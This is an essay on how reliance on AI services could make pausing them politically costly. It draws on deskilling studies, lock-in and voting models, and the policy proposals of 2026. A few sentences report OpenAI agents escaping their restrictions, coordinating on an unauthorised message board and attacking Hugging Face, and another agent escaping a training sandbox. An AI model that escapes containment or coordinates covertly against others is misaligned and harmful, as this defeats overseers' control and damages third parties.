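# How dependence on AI services raises the political cost of pausing them

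## What an AI pause takes away, and why dependence might block it

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or limit on the development or use of artificial intelligence. Its advocates usually want more time for safety work. Proposals range from stopping the training of more capable models to shutting down models that people already use. In 2026, a United States senator, more than a thousand AI company employees and the heads of several leading laboratories called for some form of restraint, or for the means to impose it later.

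One reason to doubt that a pause would hold is dependence. People depend on a service when doing without it costs them much more than it would have cost never to adopt it. If enough of society comes to rely on AI in this sense, a government that later wants to slow down has to take something away from people, and they may resist. The argument runs in steps:

1. A firm, household or public office adopts an AI service because it is cheap and useful.
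2. The adopters reorganise around it. They stop training people for the work and let the older tools lapse.
3. Losing the service now hurts more than never having had it would have.
4. Those who stand to lose oppose the measure, with votes, protests or lobbying.
5. The government declines to act, or acts and then backs down.

Suppose a small accounting firm hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent. In the first month, it could go back to the old way in an afternoon. Two years later, the bookkeeper has left, nobody remembers how the spreadsheets worked, and the firm has taken on clients it can serve only at the new, lower cost. Switching off the agent would now leave it worse off than a competitor that never bought one. The owner still might not complain to a legislator, and even if they did, the legislator might not give way.

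*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) maps routes from AI to catastrophe and argues that each step needs its own support, because evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, handing decisions to AI does not by itself establish a permanent loss of control, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of a replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument that dependence makes a pause politically harder can fail at similar steps. A firm that can move to a rival provider in a day has adopted the service without depending much on that provider, and even badly dependent users may be too scattered to organise against a pause.

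### A higher price, or an impossible one

The weaker version of the claim is that dependence raises the political cost of a pause, meaning the consequences for those who order it: lost votes, unrest, lobbying, lost allies and the risk of having to reverse the decision. The stronger version is that dependence raises this cost so much that no government would accept it, making a pause infeasible.

The weak form requires far less evidence than the strong form. A poll in which people say they would miss their AI assistant gives the weak form some support. The strong form requires something closer to a record of governments that had urgent reasons to act, tried, and failed nearly every time. The two forms also call for different policies. If dependence only makes a pause politically harder, a government can reduce the difficulty by preparing, compensating the people who lose out, or choosing its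 moment. If dependence rules out a pause, those efforts are wasted, and the only useful time to act is before people come to depend on AI services.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, draws much the same line between restraint that becomes effectively impossible and restraint that remains possible at great economic, political or social cost. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives four examples of trends that could remove the ability outright: AI chips spreading until nobody can track them, methods for training a model across many small sites, automated AI research, and the creation of dangerous models that no one could verifiably delete. The study treats societal dependence separately, as a threat to political feasibility, which puts Barnett closer to the weak form than the study's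 title might suggest.

### What stops and what keeps running

The word "pause" covers measures that differ enormously in what they do to someone who uses AI today.

| Measure | What it stops | What a current user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Development of more capable models | Future improvements; today's service continues |
| Bar on new releases | The launch of models that are finished but not yet in use | Access to a better model; today's service continues |
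| Cap on computing power | Growth in chips or data centres beyond a set limit | Little at first; later perhaps higher prices or usage limits |
| Recall | Use of a model that is already deployed | That model, and any work built closely around it |
| Service withdrawal | A whole kind of AI service, with no equivalent from another provider | The function itself |

A training pause takes away the expectation that models will keep improving, but people keep the tools they already use. That expectation can be worth a lot, and investors have paid for data centres based on it. How quickly existing models become outdated would depend on how the pause is worded. A limit on capability could still let developers update a model's knowledge or fix its faults, while a halt to all training could not.

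A cap on computing power is unusual because it leaves existing services in place and constrains them only if demand keeps growing. Developers train and run models on broadly the same kinds of chips, so the cap would affect both uses, and providers facing growing demand would have to raise prices or ration access. Combining the cap with a training pause might even improve service for a while, because chips that had been training new models could serve customers instead.

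How much a recall disrupts customers depends on whether they have a fallback, such as an older model, another provider or a manual procedure, that can take over when the service stops. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 was a recall. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for binding rules that would let government block or reverse the release of an unsafe frontier model. These two powers carry quite different political costs, because only a reversal takes away a product that customers already have.

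One of these measures can turn into another. Barnett's plan for restraint would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power but permit inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. Training is also much easier to police than inference, because by Barnett's figures a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of a few chips. But governments would have to check that chips in a rival's data centre were serving customers and not training a new model. If they did not trust the monitoring, Barnett writes, states might as a last resort power off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That would eliminate the economic benefits of inference. The training pause would then have become a service withdrawal because verification was inadequate, even though nobody had wanted to take the services away.

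If a dangerous model already exists, governments would also need to monitor or restrict inference, and some of the restrictions could affect people who had come to rely on the model.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict AI by limiting new computing power. Existing data centres would keep running, so users would feel the effects late, if at all, through higher prices and tighter usage limits.

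Sanders went further on 3 September, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He was responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack. Sanders's legislation would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years and aim to prevent superintelligence abroad as well as in the United States. Because it targets development, people who use a chatbot to draft letters would keep their access to it.

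Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. The plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Neither outline would withdraw a working service merely to slow the field down.

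The mildest proposal for present users came on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI's announcement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

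So none of the four would, on its face, take away a service that people now use, which is the loss the dependence argument relies on. Investors or firms that had planned around better models could still oppose them.

OpenAI has meanwhile imposed something close to a training pause on itself. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. Constantin describes a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company said that this came "at a real competitive cost", meaning a loss of ground to rivals that would have occurred even if no customer had noticed the pause.

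Most objections to a pause in autumn 2026 were also of this kind. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Sanders had cited, asked "Pause to do what?" and warned that stopping without a clear purpose could raise the risk of an AI takeover. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which sounds like the strong form of the claim, but his reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the appeal to benefits resembles an argument from dependence. Perhaps dependence is still too slight to matter in politics, or perhaps nobody invokes it because nobody in these debates is proposing to take a service away. We can't tell which from these statements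 alone.

AI companies may not reliably oppose a training pause. The EconoTimes article suggests that leading laboratories could gain from one, since it would let them earn back what they spent on their existing models and might hold off smaller competitors. A recall would remove that incentive because they could no longer sell those models.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

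### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is embedded in the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised society to keep control by favoring technologies, and ways of introducing them, that make mistakes easy to correct.

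AI may shorten the time in which problems are still easy to correct. Amodei notes that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, that they now write most of the code big AI companies use, and that political institutions move very slowly by comparison. If a legislature takes three years to agree that an AI service is harmful, its own staff could by then have forgotten how to work without it.

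*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this dependence might develop. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then move on to running departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI simply to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take back command, and essential infrastructure cannot be separated from AI without risking collapse. In this scenario, shutting off AI becomes more damaging over time. The paper compares AI to the power grid, which no society can shut off without immense harm.

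This is a forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a pause on other grounds. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and because a treaty without verification could not be enforced. On their account, rivalry between states could defeat a pause even if no household used AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on why people would let it happen. It argues that firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control. Investment in human skills falls even before automation arrives, because people don't want to train for work that a machine may soon do, and the lack of trained people then makes automation more likely. Individuals also lose more by opting out once much of social and cultural life runs through AI. People would not necessarily notice and coordinate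 to stop this, because companies that gain from replacing human workers can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

Governments now rely on citizens for taxes, which gives them a reason to listen to those citizens. If AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, more of the revenue will come from AI, and Kulveit and colleagues infer that the state would then have less need to answer to its people. Users' anger over a pause would matter less, but the government would have a stronger financial interest in keeping the systems running, so a pause could fail even without public protest.

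Barnett argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of holding back further development will grow, even though the risks of continuing would probably outweigh them. Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is. The list treats dependence and public support as a single pathway, which Barnett rates "Difficult" to reverse. Barnett rates five others "Almost Impossible", including continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, and rates AI companies' political influence "Reversible". These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. Barnett also acknowledges that lost jobs or misuse of AI could turn the public against it.

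Based on the difference between training and inference, Barnett recommends that a restraint regime ideally let people keep using existing AI systems, because this lowers the regime's material and political costs. This is probably the most useful idea in this literature, but it works only as long as the models already in use are safe enough to leave running.

### Why compare AI with cheap fuel

All these accounts concern the future. Few governments have tried to take an AI service away from people who relied on it, so there is little direct evidence. There is a longer record of subsidy reform, in which a government cuts or removes support that keeps the price of a good below its cost. Commonly subsidised goods include petrol, diesel, cooking gas, electricity and bread.

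Subsidised fuel resembles AI services in that people come to rely on it while it is cheap. A family may settle far from work, a farmer may buy a diesel pump, and a taxi driver may borrow for a car that is profitable only at the subsidised price. These choices are hard to undo when the price goes up, so removing the subsidy costs these people more than if fuel had always been expensive. This is the kind of dependence that matters for AI. Governments have attempted such reforms many times, in rich and poor countries, under elected and unelected rulers. Some reforms held, and others ended in reversal, meaning that the government fully or partly undid them under pressure. Researchers can therefore study how often, and under what conditions, dependence leads a government to back down, whereas writers on AI can mostly only assert that it might.

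The comparison with fuel subsidy cuts fits some kinds of pause better than others. A subsidy cut suddenly raises the price of something people already buy. A training pause does not, so evidence from fuel riots probably overstates the resistance it would meet. The same evidence probably understates resistance to withdrawing a service, because motorists who lose a subsidy can still buy petrol at a higher price, while users of a withdrawn service could not buy it at any price. Cutting a subsidy also frees public money that a government can use to compensate the losers, whereas an AI pause frees none. The closest match is a cap on computing power that makes AI services unexpectedly more expensive but leaves them on sale.

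## How cheap AI services become hard to do without

Many AI services are cheap because others, mostly investors, pay part of the bill, as a government does for subsidised petrol. Outsiders can only estimate how much investors contribute.

### Who pays for cheap AI

People who say that AI sells below cost usually cite the companies' total spending and losses, which combine the cost of answering customers with all other costs, including research and the training of future models. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays Financial Times figures that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the year's loss at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. A company could lose billions overall and still make money on every customer.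 If so, a training pause might even help it hold prices down, because it would no longer have to pay for the next model.

Whether Anthropic counts as profitable depends on which figures one uses. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a net loss of $23.3 billion, which the article attributes largely to computing costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, calls Anthropic profitable. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes an earlier paper loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect, since Anthropic had to revalue notes held by investors when its shares rose. The third-quarter margin can be positive despite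 a net loss larger than revenue only if the adjusted figure excludes very large charges. The net loss is poor evidence that Anthropic's customers pay less than it costs to serve them.

The evidence is better for particular products. On 1 November Elon Musk explained a reset of Grok Bot, his company's always-on agent, by saying that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". In *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), PitchBook judges that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost, which it can afford because advertising funds the rest of the company.

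Flat-rate subscriptions probably include another hidden subsidy. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on subscription plans until it hit their weekly limits. According to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026), a $200 monthly plan could provide up to $14,000 of use at the prices OpenAI charges software developers. OpenAI's costs are lower than those list prices, but it would lose money on such a customer unless its costs were about 1.4% of list price or less. Few customers use close to their full allowance, and their subscriptions help to pay for the heavy users.

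AI prices moved in both directions during 2026. In June Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, as PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports, while Meta introduced its first paid tiers. Meanwhile, AI was becoming more expensive for companies that use it heavily. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes a shift from subscriptions to charges based on use, and expects subscriptions to disappear. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic and OpenAI were trimming their subsidies before selling shares to the public.

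Some free offers cover a whole country. In late 2025, OpenAI gave users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans.

An AI company can end its discount by changing a price list, whereas a government that wants to end a fuel subsidy has to announce the decision and face the voters. Investors can also force the company to end its discount by refusing to put in more money. Scott Bickley, an adviser whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, thinks AI laboratories need some combination of higher prices, cheaper serving and longer-lasting equipment to become profitable, and that those unable to manage two of the three will need continued outside funding. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the largest technology firms can wait because they have enough money to absorb short-term losses.

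Some dependence may shrink before any government pauses AI, because users who came for the low price leave when it rises. Those who stay value the service enough to pay more. But if a government capped computing power just as investors were withdrawing their support, it would probably be blamed for the price rises that both caused.

People start using AI because it is cheap. Stopping hurts them more than never having started only if something else has changed in the meantime, such as their skills fading or a competitor moving ahead.

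### Lost skill

The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

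The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%. If these figures can be taken at face value, the doctors had become dependent on AI in the strict sense, since they did worse without it than before they had ever used it, and switching it on did not clearly bring them back to their old level.

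The study can't show that AI caused the drop, though, because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier figures had been unusually good by chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians apart from this study.

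*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
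|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish study may have measured a temporary effect, since its doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less watchful whenever it was off. If so, the loss would fade once the AI was permanently removed.

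The Norwegian design is the closer match to a recall, which also takes the AI away altogether. But the trial is too small to rule out a modest lasting loss. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

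A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve anyway over so long a period, which would mask a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term dip plausible but give little reason to expect permanent damage, at least among doctors who keep practising.

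### A model in which skill collapses

The situation could be much worse if people almost entirely stopped practising. Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a mathematical model of that possibility in *The enrichment paradox*. The results below come from the model and its simulations, and nobody has observed them in a real society.

The model tracks human capability, $H$, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, $D$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time like this:

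$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which happens at rate $\alpha$ and only on the share of work people still do themselves, $1-D$. Learning also depends on $H$, because people build on what they already know. The small constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets them start from nothing. The second term is forgetting, which has rate $\beta$ and gets faster as people delegate more.

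Delegation has an equation of its own:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma (K-H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, with sensitivity $\gamma$. They also copy one another, where $\bar{D}$ is the average rate of delegation and $\delta$ is the strength of the social pressure. Better AI therefore leads people to practice less, which lowers their skill and makes the AI look even better.

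In simulations of this loop, human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80. It settles at 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, drops to 0.16 at 0.90, and nearly disappears at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at an AI capability of about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. They borrow the name from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

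Suppose that AI disappears, so that $D$ is zero and people do all the work again. Forgetting stops, and capability grows at a rate of $\alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)$. This rate is $0.162\alpha$ when $H$ is 0.8 but only $0.01\alpha$ when $H$ is zero, about a sixteenth as fast. So in the model, people recover quickly from a mild loss and very slowly from a nearly total one. The Norwegian result is consistent with this, since those doctors had lost little if anything. Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but they have no case of such a recovery to check the figure against.

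Interruptions help in the model because they force people to practise. With AI capability at 0.90, human capability is 0.305 when people do 20% of tasks without AI, and 0.159 when they go without it only during occasional failures. The first figure is 92% higher than the second but less than a third of full capability, which doesn't support Park and colleagues' description of the 20% case as preserving the majority of human capability. To keep more than half, people would have to do 40% of tasks without AI.

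People who no longer do one job can get good at another. Park and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a two-skill version of the model. Moving the freed time to the second skill raised average capability, but only while the AI was good at the first skill and bad at the second. Once the AI was good at both, people's skill at both declined.

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rates from real studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study and one in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on unassisted exams than students without it. But they fitted each rate to a single observed decline, and almost any curve can fit one point. They say the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

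Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores, and got 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold is real and the tests are a fair measure, professional skills should already be heading toward collapse, but the colonoscopy studies show no loss of skill that large. Park and colleagues acknowledge that test scores may overstate what AI can do in real work, in which case the danger would be further off but no less serious.

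### Work rebuilt around AI

A firm can become dependent on an AI service even if its staff still know how to work without it. An insurer that lets an AI agent sort its claims may drop the forms its clerks relied on, promise customers an answer within the hour and let the old software licence lapse. Each change saves money while the agent works but makes it more expensive to go back to clerks.

The alternatives outside the firm can disappear too. If most insurers stop sending claims to an outside processing company, that company closes, and even insurers that never adopted AI lose their supplier. No single insurer can bring it back by switching away from AI. Similarly, a firm may be able to rehire the clerks it let go last year, but if nobody has trained clerks for ten years, there will be few to hire.

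Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that "AI lock-in" is already happening. They use the term for reliance so heavy that people lose skills, become less able to function on their own and are exposed when AI systems fail or become unavailable. They see it emerging among individuals, across society and in whole countries, and think that AI safety research should treat it as a subject in its own right. The paper's detailed scenarios range from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure. Such scenarios can show how lock-in might develop, but a government would need something like an inventory of firms' fallbacks, or a deliberate trial shutdown, to find out how many of its insurers could still process claims by hand.

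### When everyone else has adopted it

Competition may leave a firm little choice but to use AI services, even if it would rather not. The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard account of how a technology can win because others have already chosen it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) lists the reasons: people learn to use a popular technology better, it is more useful when others have it, and it gets cheaper to produce.

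In Arthur's model, firms arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. There are two types of firm, R and S, and each arrival is equally likely to be either. R firms naturally prefer A and S firms prefer B, but both also care how many others have chosen each one already, $n_A$ and $n_B$. Their payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R firm | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
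| S firm | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Suppose A is an AI bookkeeping service and B is a human bookkeeper, with payoffs in thousands of dollars a year. An R firm values the AI at 10 and the bookkeeper at 8, while an S firm values them at 7 and 10. Each earlier adopter of an option raises its payoff by 0.05 for both types of firm, so $r$ and $s$ are both 0.05.

At first every firm picks its favourite, and the lead goes back and forth by chance. An S firm will switch to AI when

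$$7 + 0.05\,n_A > 10 + 0.05\,n_B,$$

which means when AI is ahead by more than 60 firms. By the same reasoning, R firms switch to bookkeepers when those are ahead by more than 40. Once the lead passes either limit, every later firm makes the same choice and the lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in. With these numbers, AI wins about 40% of the time.

If investors pay for a discount that makes AI worth 2 more to everyone, AI needs a lead of just over 20 firms to lock in, while bookkeepers need a lead of more than 80. AI's chance of winning rises to about 80%. The discount can be temporary, because once AI is more than 60 firms ahead, new firms will choose it even at full price.

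Arthur's model is of limited use for judging a pause, because its firms choose once and never leave. It explains why firms adopt a technology, but not how hard it would be for them to give it up. In the example, a lone S firm that goes back to a bookkeeper suffers because few other firms use one. If a government withdrew AI from everyone, all the firms would go back together, and the training courses, software and agencies would return in time, though the transition could still be miserable.

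Hila treats individual users' delegation to AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Each user gains by leaving work to AI, but if they all do so without shared rules, common standards of knowledge decline. Hila thinks institutional norms could lead to a better outcome.

Business competition can work the same way. A firm that gives up AI alone loses customers to its rivals. If the rivals must give it up too, the firm no longer has to worry about that, and one that adopted AI only to keep up might not mind a general rule. Some firms may already be in this position, since the AI Now Institute reports that companies across the economy have been forcing AI into their work because they feel that a competitive business must have an "AI strategy". So competition probably does more to stop firms from quitting alone than to make them oppose a pause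 that binds everyone. Firms would still have a competitive reason to oppose a pause if they had rivals in countries that didn't take part.

### Plenty of use, less dependence

Adoption figures don't measure dependence, though they are often quoted as if they did. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

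Even if any use of AI counted as dependence, most American businesses would not yet depend on it directly, because they don't use it. Among employees, daily users are the most likely to be dependent, but even they may not be. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish every email could stop tomorrow with little trouble, while a hospital that uses an AI system once a month to plan its staffing might be unable to do so without it. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask what users would do if the service stopped, how long that would take and what it would cost, and then preferably test the answers by switching the service off for a week.

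Some firms so far seem to have little to lose from a pause. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports "sticker shock" among companies at their AI bills, and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. A firm that has saved so little may not have replaced much of its old way of working, though a firm can also reorganise at great expense and save nothing.

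The averages could also understate dependence. If the quarter of businesses that use AI includes the main payroll companies, many of the rest depend on AI without knowing it.

### One model or all of them

Much of today's reliance is on AI in general rather than on a particular model. Anthropic warned investors that its revenue is mostly based on consumption and that much of it is not under long-term contract, so many customers can leave at any time. When costs rose in spring 2026, some did leave, but they kept using AI from other suppliers. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that firms turned to Chinese and open-source models. Even the Pentagon set out to replace Claude with other companies' models.

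A single model is easier to recall when its customers have a fallback, because they lose only some time adapting their prompts and checking the results, and perhaps some quality.

Easy switching does not protect customers from a measure that covers every provider, such as a cap on computing power or a withdrawal of the service. Open models are a partial exception, because a firm that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines whatever the developer does. To withdraw the service completely, a government would also have to stop firms from running these copies.

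Easy switching between suppliers may even deepen dependence on AI as a whole. A firm with a single supplier would be wise to keep some staff who could do the work by hand if that supplier failed. A firm with five suppliers to choose from sees those staff as an unnecessary expense and lets them go. It can then cope with losing any one supplier, but would struggle if it lost all five.

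## How the loss of a service turns into opposition

A firm that would struggle without AI might still not fight a decision to take it away. People put up with many losses without taking political action.

### Losses and gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in *Prospect Theory* (1979), and in 1992 they estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Someone who counts losses double would turn down a coin toss that pays $15 for heads and costs $10 for tails, because a $10 loss weighs as much as a $20 gain.

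People also tend to want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and cash, preferred the cash once it reached $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, but only the first already thought of the mug as theirs. If AI services work the same way, a year of cheap access could make people resist a pause even if they have lost no skill and could easily do without the services.

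The evidence for both effects is contested. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler repeated the mug experiment with anonymous answers, training and paid practice, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared. John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed little endowment effect. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that many of the classic results reflect inertia, people's tendency to keep what they have whether or not losses hurt more. But a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weighted losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains on average. Loss aversion is probably real on average, but most of these experiments involve small sums and a few minutes of ownership, so applying their results to national politics is a large extrapolation.

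Inertia would also lead people to favour keeping an AI service they already use. After a withdrawal, though, it would begin to help the government, because people who had got used to doing without the service would be reluctant to go back to it.

Dependence can lead people to oppose a pause even without loss aversion. An accounting firm that can no longer keep its clients' books loses money, however its owner feels about losses. Loss aversion matters more for casual users, who might object to losing something they could replace in an afternoon. Loss aversion also suggests that a training pause should meet less resistance than a recall, because a training pause only withholds improvements that people haven't had yet.

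A service is also withdrawn on a known date, and everyone who used it notices, as the users who protested the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o model did. If the withdrawal prevents a disaster, nobody can point to the people it saved. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar problem with disaster preparation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), a study of American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

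### When voters don't know who will gain

Voters who weigh gains and losses equally can still reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this happens when people can't tell in advance which side they will be on. Suppose that 100 people vote on a reform:

| Voters | What they know beforehand | What the reform does to each |
|---|---|---|
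| 40 | They will gain | +5 |
| 15 | Nothing about their own case | +5 |
| 45 | Nothing about their own case | −3 |

The 60 uncertain voters know that 15 of them will win and 45 will lose, but not who. Each therefore expects

$$\frac{15 \times 5 - 45 \times 3}{60} = -1$$

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 to 40, although 55 people would have gained and the total gain, $55 \times 5 - 45 \times 3$, is 140. If everyone had known their own fate, it would have passed by 55 to 45.

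Dependence makes the reform harder to pass by increasing what the losers lose. If each loser lost only 1, the uncertain voters would expect to gain 0.5 and the reform would pass unanimously. Raising that loss to 3 is enough to defeat it, even though the voters are rational, aren't afraid of risk and have no money sunk in the old arrangement.

Uncertainty can also help a reform. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, everyone votes for a reform that leaves 70% of them worse off. Once it is in place, the losers find out that they lost and can repeal it, so bad reforms tend not to last. Voters who reject a good reform never find out what they missed, so it tends to stay untried. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey were unenthusiastic about trade reforms before authoritarian governments imposed them, but later became the reforms'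 strongest defenders.

*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the article with the same main title, adds that a reform can create its own supporters. People move into the activities the reform rewards, then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge. The spread of AI was not put to a vote, but it may work in a similar way, since a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI has a reason to defend it. For the same reason, a long pause could win over some of its opponents, such as a firm that had gone back to training clerks.

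Few people can be sure of gaining from an AI pause. They might include residents who don't want a data centre next door, or illustrators whose work AI is starting to replace, though a training pause would not bring back commissions they have already lost. The certain losers are easier to name: employees with shares in an AI company, firms that sell it chips and, if the pause takes away a service, the people who use it most. Most voters can't be sure whether they would gain or lose, because a pause might protect them from a layoff or a catastrophe but might also deny them cheaper legal help.

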